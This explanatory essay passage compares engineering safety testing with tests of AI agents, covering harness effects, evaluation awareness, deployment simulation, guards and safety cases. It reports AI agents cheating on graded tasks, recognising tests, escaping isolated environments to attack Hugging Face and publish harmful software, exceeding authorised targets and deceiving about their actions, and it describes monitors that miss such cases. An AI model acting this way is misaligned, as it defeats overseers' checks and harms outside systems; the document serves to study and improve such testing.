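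Training makes this worse because it favours strategies that benefit from the simulator's errors. Suppose a search compares 1,000 strategies that would all score 90 points on the real grid. The simulator's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest upward error among the 1,000 is typically about 3.2 standard deviations, or nearly 10 points, so the winning strategy scores nearly 100. Testing it again in the same simulator gives the same result, because the error is built into the simulator. A second simulator with unrelated errors would give about 90, the true score.

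A second simulator helps less if it shares some of the first one's errors. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the winning strategy would score about 95 in the second simulator. Bluebird's twin can use several flight models, so its developers could train an agent with one and test it with another. But the probabilistic model uses BADA's energy equation, and both flight models would run on the same flight records and pilot model. A more independent test would use a simulator that another team built from different data.

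Some agents also use a simulator while making decisions. Since the early L2RPN competitions, agents have simulated their most promising actions before choosing one. If the simulator uses the same equations as the test grid, the competition doesn't expose the agent to the prediction errors it would face on a real grid. The same is true of an air traffic agent that plans with the flight model used to move the test aircraft.

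### Silent running and staged authority

In silent running, also called a shadow trial, an agent receives live data and issues instructions that nobody carries out. IBTimes UK quoted Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, as saying that Bluebird aimed to run such trials by the project's end in 2026.

A shadow trial can reveal problems that a simulator's designers didn't think of, such as missing radar data or an unusual flight. It can also provide the independent test that the flight model needs, if the twin records its predictions before the aircraft fly and the team compares them with those flights instead of flights from 2019.

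But it can't fully show what would happen if the agent were in charge. Suppose two aircraft are converging, and the controller turns one of them when the agent would have waited. The turn resolves the conflict, so the agent never has to deal with the result of waiting. The team can continue the agent's version in simulation, as Waymo does after an operator takes over a car, but from then on the evidence depends on the twin again. When the agent's instructions differ from the controller's, experts still have to judge which were better.

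The next step is to let people act on an agent's advice. IBTimes UK expects several years of trials in which AI works alongside controllers before NATS considers a computer-controlled system. The European aviation regulator's guidance distinguishes three levels: AI that assists people, AI that works in a team with them, and more advanced automation. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between the second and third levels because they can choose and carry out actions that a person can override. NATS has already put the technology to a less dangerous use, assessing applicants for controller training in autumn 2025 on a platform that grew out of Bluebird (NATS, 2026).

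The FAA is starting with a system that gives advice. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) describes the $875 million system, called SMART, which recommends routes and schedules to the managers who oversee traffic as a whole. The managers can reject any recommendation, and controllers still keep aircraft apart. The first trial covers three airports around Washington. Don Beyer, a congressman whose district includes one of them, objected that the FAA was using his constituents as "guinea pigs". The chief executive of the company building SMART answers that the machine never makes a decision.

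Human approval reduces the risk only if the managers can recognise bad advice in time. Boeing also relied on people to catch a malfunction, and its tests left out the conditions that made this difficult. A simulator trial of SMART should therefore include deliberately bad recommendations and measure how many the managers reject.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. An agent that switches power lines to prevent overloads would probably qualify. Air traffic control is not on this list, and the EU regulates it mainly through aviation law.

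Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and make the system record its operation. They must also design it so that people can oversee and override it, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to the infrastructure systems on this list.

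The Act doesn't set a required level of accuracy for grid controllers, but it does require providers to test against measures and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. A provider that tested its agent in a simulator would therefore have to set the passing threshold before running the tests.

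## Language-model agents: tests in mock environments

Developers and outside institutes test language-model agents in mock environments, which are imitation workplaces, inboxes or networks built for the test. They do this because the agents can write emails, edit files, run programs and search the web, and nobody has equations for how an office or a computer network will respond. A power-grid agent, by contrast, chooses from a list of switching actions, and its simulator calculates the result from equations for electric current.

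The tester gives the model a task and some tools. A program called a harness passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the results and manages the model's memory between steps. At the end, a grader (a program, a person or another language model) scores the run. In one test that OpenAI and Apollo Research use to look for deception, the agent has to log readings, gets one above the permitted limit, and can record it accurately or falsify the log. In a typical cybersecurity test, the agent has to break into a mock computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

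### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model under two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

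| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores come from different effort settings. With effort held constant, the harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score.

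Both scores are valid, because ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with its own developer's features. If customers get those features, someone assessing what they could do with Astra should use the adapter score. The Standard score would badly underestimate the model, much as a narrow pipe in a reactor rig exaggerates friction.

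Comparing scores across harnesses can mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. The comparison suggested a thirteenfold improvement. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, which is still a huge improvement. OpenAI had already shown how much the harness affected Sol's scores in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

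The harness can also change how dangerously an agent behaves. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents' tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems during one cybersecurity test could be more than 100 times lower with the harness and instructions that ChatGPT uses in production. A test of the bare model may therefore greatly overstate the risk to ChatGPT users. But a safe result from the full product is weak evidence that the bare model, which the company's own researchers run, is safe.

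### What counts as a success

METR, a research institute that tests AI models, measures ability by a time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. Some of the model's submissions, for example, contained code to reveal the hidden tests that would be used to grade it. The time horizon depended on how METR counted these runs:

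| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The way cheating is scored can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the five tasks it cheated on are discarded, the rate is three out of five, or 60%.

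METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for deciding whether the agent did the work. But this may underestimate what the agent can do, because an agent that cheats might also have been able to solve the task properly. Discarding the runs with cheating avoids assuming that the agent would have failed, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

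METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. It also believes the prompts and exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so two institutes could give the same model the same tasks and get different horizons.

### Recognising a test

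Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, could make an agent's test results as misleading as those of Volkswagen's diesels, even if nobody programmed the agent to behave differently during tests. Researchers measure it by asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested, reading its reasoning, or examining its internal activations.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, examined whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and had 12 models answer up to five questions about each, such as whether somebody had a genuine need for the answer. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between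 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the three commercial families.

Part of such a score can come from writing style. All the models tended to judge conversations written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use. If a tester took the real conversations from Claude and the tests from another model, a judge could partly tell them apart by which model wrote them. Li and colleagues correct for this, but they can't check whether the models answer honestly.

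A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted. To find out, researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), written with Apollo Research, follows a model called o3 through a stage of training in which it learned by trial and error to solve difficult problems, before any safety training. At intervals, the researchers ran the model through Apollo's deception tests and counted how often it wrote that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests.

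The share stayed at zero throughout on tests of ability, so the model had not simply begun to call everything an alignment test. In the log-falsification test, reasoning about graders and oversight became more common while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so it was not only writing more.

In another test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would stop its release. The model reasoned more about the evaluation as training went on. When they said instead that scoring below the threshold would stop its release, there was no such increase. Measured evaluation awareness therefore depends on the incentives in the test as well as on the model.

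A model may also detect much that it doesn't mention in its answers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the internal activity of six openly available models that separated test questions from ordinary chats. In each model, at least one layer separated them with an AUROC above 0.7, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The internal evidence is fairly weak, because the 0.7 figure applies only to the best layer, and some layers did worse than chance. But it gives a reason not to assume that a model has failed to detect a test just because its answer doesn't mention one.

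According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop is hard to interpret because the newer model may have recognised fewer tests or just mentioned them less often.

### Acting on it

In the o3 study, the model reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misbehaviour fluctuated without a significant overall change. A model can recognise a test without behaving better because of it, so a tester has to measure both recognition and its effect on behaviour.

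The best evidence on how awareness of being tested affects models comes from experiments that change only that awareness. Hobbhahn (2025), of Apollo Research, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that models' covert harmful behaviour became more common when this awareness was removed and less common when it was added. The ordinary test results in those experiments had therefore made the models look safer than they were.

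Other studies found a smaller effect. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. A result for one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

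Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. An agent that treats its surroundings as fake may do things it would avoid if it treated the risk to people as real. Volkswagen's software only lowered emissions during tests, so regulators knew that real emissions were higher than the test showed. But a tester who learns that an agent recognised the test doesn't know whether the agent would behave better or worse in real use.

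Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. Declining was more useful than publishing a good score with a footnote, which readers would probably have taken as a pass.

### Forecasting behaviour after release

Even if a model never recognises a test, the test may present situations that users rarely create. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI built tests from real usage in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers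 ran the same checks on its real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

The simulated conversations largely solved the problem of models recognizing tests. Given complete transcripts, GPT-5.2 classified as tests at least 98.9% of every group of conventional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Exam-style questions and requests for a particular file often made the conventional tests recognizable. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would pass almost all the conventional tests but behave well in only about one in 20 real conversations. The figures show that GPT-5.2 could do this, but not that it does.

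In 13 cases where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half between one model and the next, the simulation correctly forecast the direction of the change 12 times. A conventional set of deliberately difficult prompts did so seven times, about as often as random guessing.

Predicted and observed rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall. The simulation was closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. The researchers fixed these predictions before they looked at the real rates, but they had updated their method after the model's release, so these were not quite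 advance forecasts.

The worst prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated surroundings. The mismatch between simulated and real surroundings caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Unlike the scaling distortion in a reactor rig, much of this mismatch can probably be removed if OpenAI makes the test software match the production software.

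Agents are harder to simulate than chats because their actions change files and other systems. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, researchers had a language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it a copy of the code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A second model then tried to identify the real session in pairs of one real and one simulated session. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitator had none of these resources. But the second model may have missed differences that a newer agent would notice.

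This approach is likely to miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and by the 3/p rule a tester would need 30 million for a 95% chance. The method's accuracy also depends on private data. With WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Outside institutes could accept that larger error when testing for common problems.

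### Tests that reached real systems

Testing an agent in a mock network is safe only if the agent can't get out of it, and in 2026 several agents got out. A reactor test rig that uses electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel doesn't have an equivalent risk, because it can't release radiation.

In July, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on several models with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mostly looking for answers to their test.

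METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another were in contact. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' actions, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

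An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. In early July, the company dealt with part of the problem as a security fault and restarted the tests. The people in charge of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

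The tasks gave the agents reason to look elsewhere for answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents had already got the right answer by cheating but kept attacking because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not do.

The breach also made the test invalid as a measurement. Runs by agents that share answers are not independent trials, so the 3/p rule doesn't apply to them.

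In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed three cases, found by searching its own records, in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems. It later found a fourth. In all four, the model was told it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic at first accepted this as an explanation, but changed its mind after rerunning parts of the session with altered evidence. It later reported that stronger hints that the surroundings were real made little difference to the model's actions, and that the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Separate copies of the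 model that saw the same computer output without the preceding session were much more likely to recognise it as real.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. A third model stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real, but it continued in most reruns.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that it took a series of unauthorised actions online. Sealing off the environment properly would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. The institute's test allowed internet access, so safety depended on the model staying within its task or on somebody stopping it.

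### The remedies and how well they have been tested

OpenAI has put more barriers between its test environments and the internet. It now requires automatic monitoring of the chain of thought whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in trial-and-error training. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

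The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitoring using what it learned from that same incident. Glaeser's formula for emergency cooling water likewise fitted the full-size tests from which he derived it. A better check would use an incident that the monitors' developers had never seen.

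Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. A separate set of monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. A monitor that relies on the model's account of events can repeat the model's mistake, so it adds less protection than an independent check of what the model did.

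Both companies also built new tests from the incidents. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra says that, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but by the 3/p rule, even 300 runs without a failure would show only that the rate was below 1%. The test also covers a kind of failure that OpenAI already knew about when it trained Astra.

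In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet.

Anthropic admits that its tests before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. Boeing made a similar omission when its pilots practised with a moving stabiliser but no faulty sensor. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

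METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. If a later model shows much less misbehavior, METR would want to know whether it behaves better or has learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary pre-release tests can't determine which.

### When the model changes

Developers update their models every few months, and repeating every test takes time. METR reused part of its earlier work when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5. It had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain serious risks. It kept that conclusion because it believed nothing critical to those risks had changed in the newer model's design, tool access or training incentives. It also measured a new time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which was in line with the trend.

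METR's approach is better than assuming that old results still hold, because METR said which changes would have invalidated them and took a new measurement. But a time horizon measures ability, and behaviour can change a great deal between two versions of one model. Misbehaviour in the log-falsification test fell from 95.2% of samples at the end of the training stage that OpenAI and Apollo studied to 0.7% in the released o3. Over the same period, it rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in the test where a high score would block the model's release. A developer who had tested only the earlier version would have greatly overestimated the released model's misbehaviour in the first test and underestimated it in the second.

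Test results can go out of date even without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more over the weeks that one model was in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during that time, and users may have been asking for different things, so the variation doesn't show that the model itself was unstable. But a test from the week of release would still have missed the variation.

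## Which engineering methods carry over to AI

Testers of language-model agents face problems that engineers have dealt with for decades, such as evidence that goes out of date and tests that leave out the failure that matters. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the assurance of critical systems, considered what AI developers could learn from that experience. They wrote their paper for a November 2024 conference held by the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The conference was about AI safety frameworks, the policies in which companies say which dangers they will test for and how they will respond.

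### Four questions for a safety framework

Bloomfield and Rushby begin by asking what counts as the system. Hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so nobody can judge software safe without knowing where it will run. The FAA certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. By the same reasoning, a language model that writes poems and the same model controlling pumps at a waterworks belong to two different systems, and evidence from the first does little to show whether the second is safe. The system also includes the people who use the model and the process for distributing updates.

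Bloomfield and Rushby then ask how good the system has to be, which is partly a social judgement. They cite an estimate that people are 100 times less tolerant of deaths caused by driverless cars than of deaths caused by human drivers. The National Academies similarly note that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service. A general-purpose model therefore can't have one acceptable failure rate. Nuclear engineers often define the worst events a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami, and AI companies' commitments likewise focus on catastrophes. Bloomfield and Rushby want companies to study ordinary uses too, because a small harm can become intolerable when it happens to millions of people.

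They argue that developers can't turn an everyday system into a critical one by putting more effort into the same methods. In testing, for example, the 3/p rule means that a team needs 3,000 runs without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate below one in 1,000, but three billion to demonstrate a rate below one in a billion.

Finally, they ask how far to trust the system, and want the answer to depend on the decision at stake. A developer should consider how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether anyone could reverse it. A company can withdraw a model from 100 customers within hours, but it can't take back published weights (the numbers that define the model), so it should have much stronger evidence before publishing them.

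The 2024 frameworks did badly on these questions. Bloomfield and Rushby found that companies relied on weak evidence such as red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and corrected problems by adjusting the same model that caused them. None of the frameworks they examined mentioned guards, which are separate, simpler systems that check or block what the main system does.

That criticism is now partly out of date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including isolated computers, network barriers and monitors, meant to limit harm if one fails. But AI testing still lacks theories for getting "from something measured to something useful", which Bloomfield and Rushby also complained about.

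The National Academies reached a compatible conclusion about machine learning in physical systems. Their report calls for changes in research, training and engineering practice, and for a shift away from judging an algorithm's performance in isolation. Gaulin reported in the magazine Lab Manager that George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania described a "critical gap" between how machine learning performs and what people expect of a safety-critical system.

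Bloomfield and Rushby largely concede a serious objection to borrowing these methods, which is that they mostly depend on knowledge AI developers lack. They divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. The first five, from describing the surroundings to checking the safety requirements, depend on knowing what the system is for, and the developers of a general-purpose model don't know this. The next two, specifying how the system works and verifying it, depend on understanding its workings, and nobody understands those of a large neural network in detail. The last step, the overall safety case, needs the results of the other seven.

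They reply that whoever builds a product around the model can carry out the first five steps for that product, and that guards can compensate for the poor understanding of the model. This is a good answer for a waterworks, but it is less convincing for a general assistant, which its developer sells directly to the public for almost any purpose.

### Predicting a large model from small ones

AI developers do have a method that looks like the scaling of reactor rigs. Before paying for a large training run, they train several small models and use a scaling law to predict how well the large one will do. A common form is

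L = E + k / Cᵃ

Here C is the amount of computing used in training, and k and a are constants fitted to the small runs. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next piece of text. E is the loss that would remain however much computing the developer used.

Suppose three small runs, each with ten times as much computing as the last, end with losses of 2.60, 2.40 and 2.24. The improvements are 0.20 and 0.16, so each tenfold increase brings 0.8 times the improvement of the one before. The next two improvements should then be 0.128 and 0.102, so a run with 100 times as much computing as the third should reach a loss of about 2.01. All the improvements after the third run add up to 0.64, which puts E at 2.24 − 0.64 = 1.60.

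The prediction is sensitive to small errors. If the third loss had been 2.25 instead of 2.24, the same calculation would give 2.05 for the large run, so an error of 0.01 would have grown to about 0.04. Developers reduce this problem by fitting the formula to many runs.

The formula is a curve fitted to past results, as Crater was, and developers use it to extrapolate from small language models to large ones. It isn't a similarity argument, because that relies on ratios derived from conservation laws being equal in the rig and the reactor, and small and large language models have no such ratios in common. But developers can test the formula across many sizes of model, whereas nobody had tested Crater with large blocks of foam before Columbia's last flight.

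The loss could also be used to regulate AI. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds, where developers would show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants to base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so in the example it would fall from 9.4 in the largest of the small runs to 7.5 in the large run.

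The other evaluations are essential, because perplexity can stay the same while a model's abilities change. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on the harness and the reasoning effort, although the underlying model was the same. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

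Even with a fixed harness, a smooth fall in loss can produce a steep rise in ability. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right and gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes the task in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%. Someone who counted only completed tasks would see almost no success in small models and then a sudden jump. A developer can therefore predict some apparently sudden abilities by measuring the individual steps, provided the developer knows which task to break into steps and the steps fail independently.

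Other changes may reflect a real difference in how the model works, much as water in a full-size reactor vessel flowed in a pattern that never appeared in small rigs. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, reportedly developed fully over a fivefold increase in computing. A developer who tested only after each tenfold increase could miss the whole transition.

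Unsafe behaviour is harder to predict than ability because it depends heavily on training done after the model has learned to predict text. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and more readily went ahead without permission. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it presented a test in which the model never exceeded its authorised target, a great improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone extending that trend would have expected the next version to be at least as good.

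OpenAI hopes to reuse GPT-6.1's base model, the version before the later training, and train it differently. So it expects that the same base model can lead to either acceptable or unacceptable behaviour. A scaling law that predicts the base model's loss can't predict which a developer will get.

Small runs can still be useful as experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. It did smaller runs first to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This resembles testing a small rig before building a large one, but without a theory to predict which results will hold at full size.

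A developer can partly make up for the missing theory by predicting a short way ahead. Before each stage of a large training run, it could write down a range for how often it expects the model to cheat or exceed its permissions, then stop if the measured rate falls outside that range. The developer would at least discover a wrong prediction before the model became much larger or received much more training. This wouldn't help with behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

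### Keeping an agent within its tested range

Engineers can write down the operational design domain of a narrow controller. The driverless shuttle in the earlier example carries passengers in daylight at up to 10 metres per second, and ACAS X takes a few numbers as input, whose ranges its designers know. A general agent accepts any text, and its developer has no measurement, comparable to the shuttle's speed, that shows when a request is outside the tested range. This matters because, according to the National Academies, a safety case succeeds only if the system works in surroundings similar to those its designers considered.

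The simplest proposal is to allow only tested uses. A delivery company could let an agent change customers' addresses and do nothing else. Testers could then cover most kinds of request, and the company could refuse the rest. This gives up most of what makes a general model valuable, but that doesn't matter if the company only needs address changes. The company would still have to test hostile text as well as ordinary addresses, because a customer can type anything into the address field, including an instruction to the agent.

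Restricting what an agent can do is often easier than restricting what people can ask of it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe viability domains, operating regions in which a system stays safe. A reactor's operators don't need to know the state of every fuel rod, because a few measurements of pressure, temperature, flow and nuclear activity show whether the core is within safe limits. A guard can enforce such limits even when engineers understand little about the system it guards.

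Suppose an agent controls the pumps at a waterworks, and a guard is meant to block any command that would take the pressure outside a safe range. The operator wants fewer than one in 10 million of the agent's commands to be dangerous and get past the guard. By the 3/p rule, testing the whole system would take 30 million commands without a failure. Testing the agent and the guard separately takes 33,000. If the agent gives 3,000 commands and none is dangerous, the operator can show that fewer than one in 1,000 of its commands are dangerous. If the guard is then tested on 30,000 dangerous commands and blocks them all, the operator can show that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. Multiplying the two limits gives one in 10 million.

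The multiplication is valid only if the dangerous commands in the guard's test resemble the ones the agent will give. An agent that looks for ways round the guard will concentrate on the commands the guard misses. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got round controls meant to keep them off the internet. A guard that checks one command at a time might also allow a series of pressure swings that together burst a pipe, just as repeated MCAS activations were worse than one.

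Guards suit harms that can be defined by a measurable limit, such as excessive water pressure. A persuasive email containing a false accusation has no such limit, and a program that could reliably recognise such an email would need something close to the abilities of a language model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards where checking an answer is easier than producing it, but checking is not clearly easier for much of what people ask general agents to do.

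OpenAI combines access restrictions with gradual release. It first runs its models in sealed environments, then has employees use them for real work, and releases them to customers only after that. It trains its most capable models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This is similar in spirit to the NRC's approval of a reactor design before questions about its steam generators were settled, since both approaches allow what the evidence supports and postpone the rest.

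The weakness of gradual release is that each review has to rely on evidence from narrower conditions than those the model will meet next. A model trained without live internet access may behave differently when it gets it. The best argument for gradual release is that each stage goes only slightly beyond the existing evidence, and the company can withdraw the model if it misbehaves. That argument holds only if the company can notice and undo the first serious failure.

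### A safety claim about a coding agent

Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the debate about safety cases for the most capable AI systems is still young. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers of 2024's systems could argue that a model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, with tests for dangerous abilities as evidence. For more capable models, they could argue instead that safeguards are effective or that the model won't use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm.

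Developers are losing the option of arguing that a model is safe because it can't do serious damage. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the company's framework. Once a model can do serious damage, a safety case has to show that it won't, or that something will stop it. Both are harder to establish with proxy evidence than inability is.

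A hypothetical company claims it can safely give a coding agent to its 1,000 employees because the agent will almost never change files outside the project it is working on. To support this claim, the company ran the agent on 3,000 tasks in a mock office, and the agent stayed inside its project every time.

Bloomfield and Rushby separate the measured claim from the useful one. Here the measured claim is that the agent stayed inside its project in 3,000 mock tasks, and the useful claim is that it will do so in employees' real work. To infer the second from the first, the company has to argue that the mock tasks resemble the real ones in everything that affects whether the agent leaves its project.

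Even if they do, the evidence is weaker than "never" suggests. The 3/p rule shows only that the agent causes fewer than one incident per 1,000 tasks. If each employee gives the agent ten tasks a day, that still allows up to ten incidents a day. The company should therefore state this limit instead of claiming that incidents never happen, and keep backups so that it can restore any files the agent changes.

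In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, reviewers add defeaters, which are stated doubts that the company must refute or accept as remaining risks. The most damaging one here is that each mock task took an hour, while employees will leave the agent running for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a small number of staff used a long-running model for real work, it failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

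Running another 30,000 one-hour tasks would not resolve this doubt. The company could narrow the claim to tasks of up to an hour and stop the agent at that limit. It could also do roughly what OpenAI did by suspending access, turning the failures into new tests, adding monitoring of whole sessions, and restoring access on a limited scale. Either response is reasonable, but tests built from known failures can't show whether next month's users will find a new one.

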